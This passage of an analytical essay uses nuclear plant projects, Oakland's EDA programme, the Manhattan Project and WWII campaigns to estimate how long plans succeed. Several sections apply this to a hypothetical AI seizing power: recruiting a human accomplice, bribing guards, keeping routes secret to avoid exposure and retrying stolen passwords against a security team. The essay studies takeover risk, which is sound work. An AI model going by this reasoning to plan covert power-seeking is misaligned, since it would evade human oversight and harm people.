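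SCE&G had its own reasons to give up after its partner left. The reactors would open too late for a federal tax credit that required them to be running by the end of 2020. That can't be the whole explanation, because Vogtle's reactors were also going to miss the deadline. World Nuclear News' *SCE&G applies to withdraw Summer licences* describes a tax deduction worth about $2 billion if the company abandoned the plant in 2017. According to Nuclear Monitor, a newsletter that campaigns against nuclear power, state law also let the utilities charge customers for a plant that never ran, if regulators agreed.

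Vogtle's four owners considered canceling the project, then jointly recommended continuing, according to Georgia CEO's *Georgia Power CEO Provides Overview of Recommendation to Move Forward* (2017). The state regulator agreed, and Georgia Power's customers kept paying a monthly surcharge for a plant that wasn't yet running. Regulators later let the company charge customers $7.56 billion of the $10.2 billion it expected to spend, and its shareholders paid the other $2.63 billion, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution.

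The case for continuing compared the cost of finishing Vogtle with the full cost of a new gas plant. The Vogtle Monitoring Group thinks gas would have been much cheaper if the owners had been starting from nothing. Leaving out money already spent is the right way to decide whether to continue, because stopping won't recover it, but it means a project can look worth finishing at every review and still turn out to be a bad purchase. The comparison also depends on an accurate estimate of the remaining cost. In April 2019 Southern Nuclear expected to finish for another $7.2 billion, and the same work ended up costing about $11.2 billion.

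The people paying also need to know what is happening. Bechtel's report on Summer was confidential until September 2017, when the governor released it over the objections of Santee Cooper's lawyers. Bechtel had finished it 19 months earlier, and work on the plant had stopped a month before the release. Courts later convicted former executives of fraud (American Nuclear Society, *SC Nuclear Summit focuses on V.C. Summer*, 2025). Santee Cooper said it based its decision to stop largely on cost and schedule data that the contractors supplied after the bankruptcy. Better information might have led the owners to end the project sooner, or to fix it while that was cheaper.

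The Summer plant may still be finished. In December 2025 Santee Cooper approved an agreement for the investment company Brookfield to study whether to complete the reactors. If Brookfield goes ahead, it will pay $2.7 billion and Santee Cooper will keep about a quarter of the plant. The Governor's Nuclear Advisory Council's *Fairfield Nuclear Project Update* (2026) describes workers cleaning the site, checking old records and scanning the rooms, and says Brookfield has applied for a grid connection in 2031. Nobody has committed to construction yet, but according to the American Public Power Association, Santee Cooper said on 30 June 2026 that Brookfield had met its first milestones and planned to make a final decision in early 2028.

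### Late plans, stopped plans and AI agents

Summer's owners ended the project because they no longer wanted to pay for it, not because its engineers reached a step they couldn't complete. Vogtle had much the same faults and now has two working reactors, so Summer's could probably have worked too. Anyone who counts abandoned projects as evidence that long plans break down needs to explain cases like Summer separately, because somebody with the power to stop the plan chose to stop it.

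Delay makes cancellation more likely because it gives people more time to change their minds. If sponsors have a 1% chance of cancelling a project each month, a project that runs seven years late has a 43% chance of surviving the extra 84 months. An AI would face the same risk if it depended on a company for computers or money.

Many of the causes of delay at the two plants wouldn't affect a single agent working in software. It wouldn't have to find ironworkers or store pipes in a muddy yard, and it wouldn't get tired from overtime. Some of the trouble came from splitting the work between companies. Bechtel thought engineers were slow to answer the builders' questions mostly because of commercial disputes, which wouldn't arise if one agent did both jobs.

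Other causes would remain, because an agent can still start work before it has settled the design, or count a job as done without checking it. It can also schedule no time for corrections, as Southern Nuclear did in 2019 when it assumed construction would need no rework. AI agents already tend to miss their first mistake on a long task, and later work can then depend on that mistake, much as Vogtle's testing depended on cables that nobody had inspected.

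Such mistakes are usually easier to fix in software. A programmer can restore yesterday's version of a file in seconds and test a change on a copy, while Vogtle's crews had to take out installed cables. An agent can also wait without paying thousands of workers. But these advantages shrink when a plan depends on people and equipment outside the computer. An agent that needs a laboratory, a supplier and a human accomplice has to wait for all of them, and if someone becomes suspicious, it can't undo that.

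## Oakland's public works and the Manhattan Project: one chain of steps or several routes

Santee Cooper ended the Summer project just by refusing to pay for it. A plan that needs the consent of many partners can stall even if none of them opposes it. The classic example comes from Oakland, California, which had high unemployment in the 1960s, especially among young black men. In 1966 the Economic Development Administration (EDA), a new federal agency, announced it would spend $23 million there on projects that would create about 3,000 jobs.

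The political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky told the story in *Implementation* (1973). One of the main projects was a maintenance hangar for the airline World Airways. EDA would fund the hangar, the Port of Oakland would build it and lease it to World, and World would hire local people who had long been out of work. O'Toole (2011) points out in *The EDA in Oakland* that the money was available, local leaders seemed to like the idea and there was little sign of conflict. Yet several years later, almost nothing had been achieved.

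World refused to sign a contract that would let EDA take money back if the airline hired too few people, so EDA settled for a hiring plan. In 1968 the port said the hangar would cost nearly $5 million more than expected and asked EDA to pay the difference. EDA tried to get better hiring promises from World in return, and did not turn the port down until early 1969. That year World replaced its hiring plan with one that promised fewer jobs for minorities. The training scheme needed approval from World, EDA, a state agency and two other federal departments. They negotiated for nearly two years before one of the two departments vetoed it. Nobody signed a contract for the hangar's architectural plans until mid-1971. By then the programme had created perhaps 100 jobs, few of which had gone to the long-term unemployed.

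Oakland's mayor, John Reading, thought this verdict was unfair. In *EDA and the Objectives of Regional Development Policy*, Miernyk (1977) quotes Reading's letter to the *New York Times*, which said that a port terminal and an industrial park had created more than 5,000 jobs, about 40% of them for minorities. The number came from the port, which had received much of the money. Miernyk couldn't settle the dispute, because the official employment figures covered five counties. But if the mayor was even half right, parts of the programme were late but did not fail, though the hangar and the training scheme still look like failures.

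### Seventy agreements

Pressman and Wildavsky thought the causes were "of a prosaic and everyday character." People had to get approvals from one another and then stick to what they had agreed. Pressman and Wildavsky counted 30 points in the programme where somebody had to make a decision before work could continue. A decision often needed the consent of several participants, so the programme required 70 agreements in all.

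They then treated the programme as a serial plan, in which one refusal is enough to stop everything. For 70 independent agreements, the arithmetic is:

| Chance of each agreement | Chance of all 70 | Number of agreements that brings the chance below half |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.00002% | 4 |
| 90% | 0.06% | 7 |
| 95% | 3% | 14 |
| 99% | 49% | 69 |

Even if each partner says yes 80% of the time, a programme that needs 70 such agreements would succeed about once in six million attempts. If every partner said yes but each agreement took three weeks, reaching all 70 one after another would still take four years.

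If these odds were typical, hardly any federal programme would ever get through. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, treats this as a paradox, and EDA's own record shows why. According to Miernyk, the agency had committed money to 3,008 public works projects by June 1973. Most of the money spent on such projects went to water systems, sewers and similar amenities, which probably needed fewer agreements than a hangar with a hiring plan attached. But even a project that needed only 20 agreements would get all of them about 1% of the time at 80% each. So either people agreed much more often than that, or a refusal wasn't usually the end of the matter. (Committing money to a project isn't the same as finishing it, so the 3,008 projects don't give us a success rate.)

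Alexander concluded that the probabilities had no empirical basis and that the model fits only one special case. O'Toole adds that Pressman and Wildavsky started with a gripping story and fitted the theory to it afterwards. The calculation shows that many small risks could have made the programme fail, but not that they did.

The story also suggests that the project failed because World wanted a hangar, while EDA wanted jobs for the unemployed. Once EDA had given up the power to take its money back, World had little reason to hire people it wouldn't otherwise have hired. The same conflict came up in the negotiations over the contract, the overrun and the hiring plan, so these problems weren't independent. A programme with only ten agreements could have failed for the same reason.

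### Retries, packages and momentum

In 1982 another political scientist, Elinor Bowen, replied that the model leaves out most of what people do when somebody says no. They ask again, for a start. Suppose each agreement still has an 80% chance, but the planners can make several independent attempts at it:

| Attempts allowed per agreement | Chance of each agreement | Chance of all 70 |
|---|---|---|
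| 1 | 80% | 0.00002% |
| 2 | 96% | 6% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 57% |
| 4 | 99.84% | 89% |

With three attempts, an agreement fails only if all three do, which happens 0.8% of the time (0.2³). The whole programme's chance of success then rises from almost zero to slightly better than even. This takes little extra work, because most people agree at once. The planners would make an average of 1.24 requests per agreement, or about 87 requests for all 70.

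This result depends heavily on the attempts being independent. If someone refuses because they are busy or in a bad mood, it makes sense to ask again next week. If they refuse because the plan would cost them money, they will probably refuse next week too. Suppose that half of the refusals are permanent, so that each participant has a 10% chance of never agreeing. Then even unlimited retries can't raise the programme's chance of success above 0.06%. If each participant has only a 1% chance of never agreeing, the limit is 49%.

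Bowen also considered packaging, in which planners settle several agreements together. If they could turn 70 agreements into ten packages, each with an 80% chance of approval, all ten would be approved 11% of the time. Packaging works when people can trade, accepting a part of the deal they dislike to get another part they want. Grouping decisions doesn't by itself make agreement more likely. If seven people would each independently agree 80% of the time, all seven will agree only 21% of the time, whether they meet together or separately.

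Momentum can also make later agreements easier to get. People like to join a project that seems to be succeeding, and officials don't want to be the only ones blocking it after everyone else has signed. Suppose the first participant has a 20% chance of refusing, and each agreement makes the next participant a tenth less likely to refuse. Without any retries, the chance of getting all 70 agreements is then about 12%. Momentum can also work against a project, as it did at Summer, where one owner's withdrawal helped persuade the other to stop.

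Finally, planners can shrink the plan by dropping the parts that need the most agreement. This makes the plan more likely to be completed but may defeat its purpose. Oakland could have built a hangar without a training scheme or a hiring plan, but then EDA would only have been subsidising an airline.

The success of an AI's plan depends a lot on whether the agent can try again after a step fails. It can usually rerun a program that crashes, and an official who refuses to sign a form may agree a few days later. But a guard who refuses a bribe is unlikely to accept one later, and may have called the police. A plan can therefore have hundreds of steps that the agent can retry and still depend mainly on the three or four that it can't.

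### Several routes to the bomb

Retrying a step helps only if somebody knows a method that might work. The leaders of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, didn't know which of their methods would work, so they paid for several at once.

A bomb needed either enriched uranium or plutonium, and nobody had made either in large amounts. By the spring of 1942 scientists had three promising ways to enrich uranium and two types of reactor that might produce plutonium. James Conant, a chemist who helped direct the research, warned that dropping some of these methods might unknowingly eliminate the fastest. The committee in charge recommended going ahead with all five.

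The Manhattan Project didn't build all five methods at full scale. Its leaders dropped the centrifuge, an enrichment method, later in 1942 and kept one type of reactor as a small backup. The methods they did pursue had serious problems. At one uranium plant, General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the project, had to send the huge magnets back to the manufacturer for rebuilding. At another, workers were putting up one of the largest buildings in the world while chemists still couldn't make the plant's most important component. In 1944 Groves added a third enrichment method, which the navy had been developing separately.

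None of these three methods did the whole job well alone. In 1945 managers ran the plants in sequence, so that each one improved the material it received from the one before. They had paid for alternatives and ended up linking them in a chain. A simple model in which every route either succeeds or fails leaves out the possibility that routes which fall short on their own can work in combination.

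The bomb's designers also needed an alternative. Scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory Robert Oppenheimer directed, had planned to use a gun-type design for both uranium and plutonium. In 1944 their tests on reactor-produced plutonium showed that the design wouldn't work with it. In July Oppenheimer dropped the plutonium gun and reorganised the laboratory around implosion, a design that a small group had been studying since 1943. Implosion was harder to get right, and some senior colleagues had doubted that it was worth the trouble. The laboratory successfully tested an implosion bomb on 16 July 1945, about a year after the change.

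If the project had depended on plutonium and the gun type alone, it would have had no workable design that summer. But the gun type still worked with uranium, and the Hiroshima bomb used that combination. The Nagasaki bomb used plutonium and implosion. Together the two bombs killed more than 100,000 people.

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, several times the figure in the plan that President Roosevelt approved at the end of 1942. More than half of the money went to the uranium plants and the town around them in Tennessee. The project also came too late for its first purpose. Many of the scientists had joined because they feared Germany would get a bomb, but Germany surrendered two months before the first test. The project would count as over budget in Flyvbjerg's database, but it still produced the bomb dropped on Hiroshima.

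### What spare routes cost, and when they fail

Suppose a planner has four independent routes to a goal, and each has a 40% chance of working. All four fail only 13% of the time (0.6⁴), so at least one works 87% of the time. (The 40% is an illustration, not an estimate of what Groves faced.) A sceptic who examined the routes one at a time could correctly predict that each would probably fail, but wrongly conclude that the plan would probably fail too.

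If each route costs $100 million, trying all four at once costs $400 million, and the planner will usually use only one or two. Trying them one after another and stopping at the first success costs about $218 million on average, for the same 87% chance of success, but may take four times as long. Groves was in a hurry and had a wartime government paying, so he tried several routes at once. A planner with plenty of time and little money would try them one at a time.

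Extra routes help less when a plan must stay secret, because each one needs people, supplies and messages that someone might notice. Suppose each route has a 40% chance of working and a 30% chance of exposing the whole plan, and that exposure ends it. With one route, the plan succeeds 28% of the time. A second route raises this to 31%, but a third lowers it to 27% and a fourth to 21%. If the chance of exposure were only 10% per route, four routes would be worth having. The Manhattan Project had Soviet spies inside it, but they didn't endanger the plan because they wanted to copy the bomb, not stop it.

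The 87% also depends on the routes failing for different reasons. Suppose each route still has a 40% chance overall, but some of the risk comes from a shared problem that would ruin all four:

| Chance of a problem that ruins every route | Chance that at least one route works |
|---|---|
| 0% | 87% |
| 20% | 75% |
| 40% | 59% |
| 60% | 40% |

In the last row the shared problem accounts for all of the risk, so four routes are no more likely to succeed than one. Adding more routes can't help, because the plan's chance of success can't exceed the chance of avoiding the shared problem. All the Manhattan Project's routes needed uranium ore, scarce wartime materials and the president's support. Losing any of these could have stopped both the uranium plants and the reactors.

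Germany's wartime nuclear programme had fewer alternatives. Its scientists chose a type of reactor that needed heavy water, and nearly all their supply came from one plant in Norway. Saboteurs damaged the plant in February 1943, American bombers attacked it that November, and a saboteur's bomb sank a ferry carrying much of the remaining stock in February 1944. The programme would probably have failed anyway, because the German army had already decided in 1942 that a bomb was too distant to be worth a huge effort, but a plan that relies on one supplier still gives its opponents an obvious target.

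A planner can also add alternatives to single steps without duplicating the whole plan. Suppose a plan has two steps, with two methods for each step and a 50% chance that any given method works. Two complete, separate plans give a 44% chance that at least one succeeds. If either method for the first step can be combined with either method for the second, the chance rises to 56%. The cost is the same, but a failure at one step no longer wastes the work on the other. Los Alamos had only part of this advantage, because the gun-type design worked with only one of the two materials.

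The obvious way to add redundancy with AI agents is to run several copies on the same task. But copies of one model may share a weakness, so they can all make the same mistake with equal confidence. Hägele, Gema and colleagues distinguish bias, where the model makes the same error every time, from variance, where errors differ from run to run and another attempt can help. They find that errors become more random on longer tasks. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because although an agent that fails at random can often succeed by trying again, it must be able to tell which attempt worked, and the failures must not have ruined anything.

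### Multiplying stages in arguments about AI risk

People who estimate the risk from AI also disagree about when to multiply. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith split one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six claims and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones were true:

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan and act strategically | 65% |
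| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some of the systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

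Yudkowsky's criticism in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* applies to arguments of this kind. He allows that a low estimate of Donald Trump's chances might not have been crazy. His main objection is that Nate Silver estimated the probabilities of the later stages without assuming success in the earlier ones.

Treating linked steps as independent can make success look far less likely than it is. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a box of matches is damp, in which case none will light, and otherwise they all will. Someone who gives each of ten matches a 50% chance and multiplies will put the chance of lighting all ten at about one in a thousand. The right answer is 50%, because once the first match lights, the rest are certain to. Oakland's 70 agreements could have been a little like this, if a few facts about World and EDA decided most of them.

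Small errors also compound when they all lean the same way. If Carlsmith was ten percentage points too low on each of his first five claims, and the last is certain, the combined probability rises from 5% to 13%. If he was ten points too high on all six, it falls to 1.6%. A forecaster who never goes above 80% on any claim will give ten claims a combined probability of at most 11%, even if each is nearly certain.

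The same method can make disaster look likely. Suppose that surviving advanced AI requires six things to go right and each has a 70% chance, which makes the chance of survival 12%. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky also works, has argued that this picture is closer to the truth, since AI could go badly in many ways and people would have to avoid them all. Each side therefore gets a low probability for the outcome it divides into steps, whether that is catastrophe or safety.

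Lists of alternatives can mislead too. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that slightly overestimating many separate routes can make almost any event look probable. If ten independent routes to a disaster each have a 2% chance, the total is 18%. A forecaster who gives each route 10%, because 2% seems overconfident, gets 65%. The same error could inflate an argument that an AI would have many ways to succeed. It is also a reason to treat the four routes at 40% above only as an illustration.

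Defenders of stepwise estimates accept these warnings but object to the name "multiple-stage fallacy", which makes it easy to dismiss an estimate just for having stages. For example, when Yudkowsky criticised Kaufman's estimate for cryonics, it wasn't obvious which of the listed mistakes Kaufman had made.

People may also fail to multiply probabilities when they should. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (van Gelder, 2016) discusses the claim that people often make this mistake with chains of independent events, and suggests that Yudkowsky's analysis may help explain why. A burglar with a 90% chance of opening each of ten locks gets through all of them only 35% of the time if the locks are independent, which is lower than most people would guess. But real burglars differ in skill, and one who has opened nine locks will probably open the tenth. People used to cases like that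 may learn not to multiply, and then be too optimistic when the steps really are independent.

Splitting an estimate into stages also shows where people disagree. Two people who put the risk at 5% and 50% may find that they agree on five of Carlsmith's six claims and differ only on whether safe systems are much harder to build, so they know what to argue about. They can also revise the estimate as stages pass. By late 2026 companies were selling agents that plan and act over many hours, so a forecaster should now give Carlsmith's first two claims more than the 52% he gave them together in 2021. If both were certain and the other four stayed the same, his 5% would become about 10%.

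A forecaster should likewise revise the odds that an AI's long plan will succeed, since an agent that has completed fifty hard steps is probably more reliable than the forecaster first assumed.

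## Three military campaigns: France 1940, the Soviet Union 1941, Arnhem 1944

Military plans face an enemy who is trying to make them fail. The Oakland hangar project didn't have one, because World Airways and EDA wanted different things from the hangar but neither was trying to wreck it. An army with a sound plan, plenty of fuel and good weather can still fail because the enemy moved a division overnight. An AI that tried to seize power would probably face similar resistance once people noticed.

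Three campaigns from the Second World War show how much an opponent can change a plan's chances. Germany defeated France in six weeks. A year later it attacked the Soviet Union with much the same army and failed. In Operation Market Garden in 1944, the Allies tried to capture a series of Dutch bridges within days and took all but the last, at Arnhem.

| | France, 1940 | Soviet Union, 1941 | Market Garden, 1944 |
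|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Cut off the Allied armies in Belgium, then defeat France | Destroy the Red Army and reach a line from Arkhangelsk to the Volga | Capture the bridges up to Arnhem and get across the Rhine |
| Timetable | Cross the river Meuse by the fifth day | 9 to 17 weeks | Reach Arnhem in two or three days |
| First serious departure from the plan | Commanders halted their own tanks on 17 May | Far more Soviet divisions appeared than the planners expected | Germans blew up a bridge on the first afternoon |
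| Result | France gave up after six weeks | The advance stopped after 24 weeks, short of Moscow | The British withdrew from Arnhem after nine days |

### France, 1940

General Franz Halder, the German army's chief of staff, first planned to attack mainly through central Belgium, where the Allies expected him. In January 1940 a German aircraft carrying parts of the plan came down in Belgium. General Erich von Manstein had been arguing for a riskier plan, which Hitler adopted in February. One German force would invade the Netherlands and Belgium to draw the best Allied troops north. Seven of Germany's ten armoured divisions would go through the Ardennes, a hilly forest with few good roads, cross the Meuse and drive to the Channel coast behind the Allies.

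The plan needed at least four things to go right. The Allies had to fall for the feint in Belgium, and they had to leave the columns in the Ardennes alone. The Germans had to cross the Meuse before French reinforcements arrived. Then the long, thin line of tanks had to reach the coast without anyone cutting through it. General Fedor von Bock, who commanded the northern force, complained that Halder was cramming tanks onto a few mountain roads as if air power didn't exist. Halder reportedly answered critics that he would stick with the plan even if it had only a 10% chance of success.

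The Allies did most of what the German plan required. They sent their best troops into Belgium, and the French commander, Maurice Gamelin, sent his main reserve towards the Netherlands. Pilots reported long columns in the Ardennes, where about 41,000 vehicles were queuing on a few roads, but their superiors didn't order a large air attack. On 13 May, the fourth day, German infantry crossed the Meuse at Sedan under cover of bombers. The French had expected them to wait for heavy guns. That evening French gunners fled after a false report of tanks. A French counter-attack that might have caught the infantry without tanks didn't start until the next morning, when German tanks were already crossing.

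A better prepared defence could have stopped the Germans. The Allies had more tanks than Germany and nearly twice as many guns. At Gembloux in Belgium, where the French had expected an attack, they held off a German armoured corps on 14 and 15 May, although it had more tanks. They had to retreat because the Germans had broken through at Sedan.

The plan depended heavily on four Allied mistakes, but most of them followed from one belief, that a serious attack through the Ardennes would take much longer to arrive. If each of the four had a 60% chance and they were independent, the plan would have a 13% chance of working, but if all four depended on that one belief, its chance would be close to 60%. The Germans had considered this in their war games that winter, in which the intelligence officer who played the French commander assumed that the commander would react slowly.

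The Germans also made mistakes. On 17 May their commanders, afraid of a counter-attack, ordered the leading tanks to stop. General Heinz Guderian offered to resign, and his superiors let him continue with what they called a reconnaissance in force. His tanks reached the Channel on 20 May. On 24 May Hitler approved another halt near Dunkirk, and about 338,000 Allied soldiers eventually escaped by sea. But France had lost its best armies and couldn't replace them in time, and it signed an armistice on 22 June.

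### The Soviet Union, 1941

Exactly a year later, about three million German soldiers invaded the Soviet Union, along with several hundred thousand troops from Germany's allies. Many of the same generals led them, again using armoured columns to break through and close behind the enemy. An early draft of the plan by General Erich Marcks allowed 9 to 17 weeks for the whole campaign, including the capture of Moscow.

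The planners assumed that most of the Red Army would fight within about 500 km of the border, that they could destroy it there, and that the Soviet Union couldn't raise another in time. The first two assumptions were roughly right, and on 3 July Halder wrote in his diary that Germany had probably won the campaign in two weeks. The third was badly wrong. On 11 August he wrote that the army had expected about 200 Soviet divisions and had already counted 360. By the end of the year the Germans had destroyed more than 200, about as many as they had thought existed, but the Red Army was still fighting. They had completed the step they planned, but it didn't have the effect they expected.

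Distance made the German army in the Soviet Union harder to supply. Moscow is about 1,000 km from where the invasion began, more than four times as far as Sedan is from the Channel. A truck that drives 1,000 km instead of 250 makes about a quarter as many deliveries a month and burns four times as much fuel on each. German supply officers thought trucks could support the army for only about the first 500 km. Trains could have carried more, but Soviet tracks were wider than German ones, so engineers had to move the rails. In October, rain also turned the roads to mud.

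The Germans also disagreed about what to capture. Halder and most of the senior generals wanted to attack Moscow. Hitler cared more about Leningrad in the north and the farms, coal and industry of Ukraine in the south. In late August he sent Guderian's tanks south, where they helped trap about 600,000 Soviet soldiers near Kiev. The main attack on Moscow began only at the start of October. Some generals later blamed this detour for the defeat, but they had a motive to blame Hitler, who was dead and could not reply. An earlier attack on Moscow would have left a large Soviet force on its flank, and German supply lines were already strained in August.

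By the end of November Halder had counted about 743,000 casualties, 23% of the original force. The Soviets had meanwhile moved more than 1,500 factories east and brought up new armies, including troops from the Far East. On 5 December they counter-attacked outside Moscow. Germany had taken about 1.6 million square kilometres without reaching its planned line, and the failed invasion killed millions of people.

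The Soviets won where the French had failed because they could lose an army the size of France's and carry on, not because they made fewer mistakes. Stalin ignored repeated warnings of the attack, and he refused to let his armies leave Kiev until it was too late. An attacker who relies on the enemy's mistakes needs them to be fatal, and whether they are depends on how much the enemy can lose and still keep fighting.

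### Arnhem, 1944

By September 1944 the Allies had driven the Germans out of most of France. Field Marshal Bernard Montgomery, the senior British commander in the area, wanted to cross the Rhine before the Germans recovered. In his plan, three airborne divisions would land by parachute and glider to seize the bridges along about 100 km of road through the Netherlands. Tanks would drive up the road and join them, reaching the last bridge, at Arnhem, in two or three days.

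This was very nearly a serial plan. The road had five main crossings, and if the chance of capturing each was 80%, the chance of capturing all five was 33% (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The road also crossed a canal between Grave and Nijmegen, where the Americans needed only one of several bridges. The plan also assumed that the Germans near Arnhem were weak, that the weather would allow landings on three successive days, and that a single road could carry a whole army corps.

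| Crossing | First day, 17 September | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Son | Germans blew up the bridge | Engineers built another, and tanks crossed on 19 September |
| Veghel | Americans captured the bridges | Germans cut the road nearby twice, and the Allies reopened it |
| Grave | Americans captured the bridge | Americans held it |
| Nijmegen | Germans kept the bridge | Americans and British captured it on 20 September |
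| Arnhem | British captured only the northern end | Germans retook it by 21 September |

The Allies had brought bridging equipment in case the Germans destroyed a crossing, so they could replace the bridge at Son overnight. At Nijmegen, the American division first secured high ground outside the town and sent only a small force to the bridge, and German reinforcements arrived in time to stop that force. Three days later, American soldiers paddled canvas boats across the wide river Waal, in daylight and under fire, so the Allies could attack the bridge from both ends.

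Both repairs worked, but they took too long. The tanks lost half a day at Son and more than a day at Nijmegen. Planners had expected a division of about 10,000 men to hold the bridge at Arnhem. The British landed 10 km or more away, and German troops blocked most of them, so only about 740 men reached the bridge. Those men held out for about three and a half days. When Allied tanks crossed at Nijmegen on the evening of 20 September, they were still about 17 km from the Arnhem bridge, and the Germans overran its last defenders early the next morning.

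Vogtle's owners could repair a mistake a year late and still get a working reactor, but at Arnhem a late repair was almost as bad as none. Every delay on the road to Arnhem used up some of the time the men there had. If engineers could fix half of all failed crossings in time, each crossing would have a 90% chance of success and the whole plan a 59% chance.

The crossings weren't independent either, because a delay at one gave the Germans time to strengthen the next. Field Marshal Walter Model, who commanded the German forces in the area, happened to have his headquarters just outside Arnhem. Two SS armoured divisions were nearby, recovering from heavy losses. Allied intelligence had reports of the divisions, but the commanders went ahead.

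Montgomery later called the operation 90% successful. That isn't absurd as a measure of distance, since the Allies had captured about 100 km of road and four of the five crossings. But the operation was meant to cross the Rhine, and the first four crossings were of very little use for that without the fifth.

### How often the side that starts a war wins

Three campaigns can't tell us how often attackers fail. Political scientists have counted whole wars instead, which can each include many campaigns. Lindley and Schildkraut, in *Is War Rational?*, examined 79 wars between states from 1815 to 1991. They averaged the results from two databases that judge outcomes differently:

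| Period | Number of wars | Initiator won | Initiator lost | Tie or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1815–1900 | 32 | 73% | 20% | 6% |
| 1901–1991 | 47 | 43% | 37% | 20% |
| 1946–1991 only | 23 | 33% | 39% | 28% |
| All | 79 | 55% | 30% | 15% |

The large fall since 1945 is based on only 23 wars, and different results in three of them would move the figure by 13 percentage points. An earlier study by Wang and Ray (1994), which counted only wars involving great powers since 1495, found something closer to the opposite trend. Lindley and Schildkraut report that initiators in that study won 56%, 52% and 53% of the time in the first three centuries, then 74% in the nineteenth and 67% in the twentieth.

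How often attackers succeed also depends on what counts as winning. Lebow (2025), in *Why Nations Still Fight*, says that initiators since 1648 have won about half their wars militarily but achieved their political goals in only about a quarter. Slantchev (2003), in *How Initiators End Their Wars?*, found that initiators won a full victory in 25% of 104 wars, made gains in 36%, made concessions in 29% and were defeated in 11%. Their success rate in those wars is therefore 25% if only full victories count, and 61% if gains count too.

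Reiter (2010) explains in *A Closer Look at Case Studies on Democracy, Selection Effects, and Victory* that most databases count as the winner the side that better achieved its military goals by the end of the war. That rule makes Germany's 1940 campaign against France a victory. He says a rule based on who benefited in the long run would make it a German defeat. He prefers the narrower rule because people can usually agree on who captured a territory but may argue for decades about whether it was worth having.

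Even deciding who started a war can be difficult. In one database, the initiator is the first state to take military action of any kind, which makes Poland the initiator of the Second World War. Lindley and Schildkraut sensibly count Germany instead. Stam, Reiter and Horowitz checked 95 wars on a standard list and concluded that more than 30% needed a correction to the participants, the initiator, the outcome or whether the war belonged on the list. They also split the world wars into smaller ones, which matters here because Germany's victory in France and its defeat in the Soviet Union would otherwise count as a single loss.

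Leaders attack enemies they think they can beat, at a time they choose, so countries that start wars should win more often than a country in an average pairing would. But an enemy that is sure to lose may give in without fighting, which removes some of the easiest victories from the record. Reiter and Stam found in *Democracies at War* (2002) that democracies win about 80% of their wars. Reiter's main explanation is that elected leaders risk losing office if they lose a war, so they are more selective about starting one.

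An AI could wait years for a good opportunity. But leaders also choose their wars, and they often choose badly. In Lebow's 88 cases since 1945, nearly three-quarters of uses of force involved miscalculation. He thinks leaders usually ignored information they needed and already had, and often planned only the opening stage, with no "Plan B". These mistakes are closer to the planning fallacy than to bad luck, and a careful AI might avoid them.

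### Whether longer wars are harder to win

Attackers do worse in long wars. Lindley and Schildkraut found that wars the attacker lost lasted 27% to 61% longer than wars it won, depending on the database. Nakao's *Democratic Victory and War Duration* (2022) counted 33 wars fought by democracies, including wars they did not start. The democracies won 77% of the wars that ended within 18 months, but only three of the seven that went on longer.

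This supports the sceptic less than it first appears to, because wars, like building projects, get longer when they go wrong. A country that plans a quick victory and gets one never fights a long war. Suppose an attacker is 80% sure that it is the stronger side. Each month, the war has a 50% chance of staying undecided if the attacker is right and an 80% chance if it is wrong. After three undecided months, the chance that the attacker is the stronger side has fallen to 49%. It falls even though the war hasn't weakened the attacker, because the war's length is evidence that the enemy is stronger than it looked.

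Slantchev partly avoids this problem by predicting each war's length from facts known beforehand, such as the terrain and the balance of forces, rather than using its actual length. Initiators still did worse in wars he predicted would be long. This is better evidence, but it doesn't isolate the effect of time, because evenly matched opponents are harder to beat and also tend to fight longer wars.

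A long war can also hurt the country that started it by giving other countries time to join the defender. Initiators won 32 to 41 of the 62 wars that no other country joined, depending on the database, but only two of the nine in which another country joined the defender. Nine wars are too few for a precise estimate, but Germany's experience after 1941 was similar.

### Friction and adaptation

In *On War*, the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz uses the word "friction" to explain why armies fall short of their plans even when nothing dramatic happens. "Everything is very simple in War," he writes, "but the simplest thing is difficult." He compares this to the experience of a traveller who expects to finish the last two stages of a day's journey easily, then finds no fresh horses, bad roads and a dark night, and is glad to arrive at all. In war, fog stops a report from reaching the general,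 rain makes a three-hour march take eight, and any individual in an army can cause a delay.

Adaptation, unlike friction, means that the enemy changes what he does because of what the attacker has done. A rough test is whether the trouble would have happened if the enemy had stayed where he was. At Arnhem, friction included the many British radios that didn't work over the distances involved and the bad weather that delayed the Polish parachute brigade by two days. The Germans adapted when Model set up blocking lines between the landing zones and the bridge, and when their attacks cut the road near Veghel. In the Soviet Union, the mud was friction and the new armies were mostly adaptation. The Germans also misjudged how many reservists the Soviets already had, which was a factual error rather than friction or adaptation.

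Friction can help a plan. At Grave, one American platoon got its signal to jump late, landed close to the bridge and helped capture it that day. An enemy who understands the plan may also help it by accident, but rarely for long.

Repeated attempts also help more against friction than against an opponent who learns from them. A stolen password, for example, probably won't work again after the security team has noticed it. Suppose the first attempt has a 50% chance of working. If friction is the only obstacle, three independent attempts at 50% each give an 88% chance that at least one works. If an opponent learns from every attempt and halves the chance of the next one, to 25%, then 12.5% and so on, three attempts give a 67% chance, and even an unlimited number would give only 71%.

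Greater skill usually reduces friction. A good staff leaves spare time in the schedule, tests its radios and brings a spare bridge. Clausewitz thought that experience helped most, and that nobody could get it from theory alone. He also wrote that a strong will can overcome friction but may wear out the army in the process. This happened to the Germans outside Moscow. An AI agent could run thousands of rehearsals of the parts of its plan that take place on a computer. But it would face its own kinds of friction, such as software that changes without warning and people who don't answer emails.

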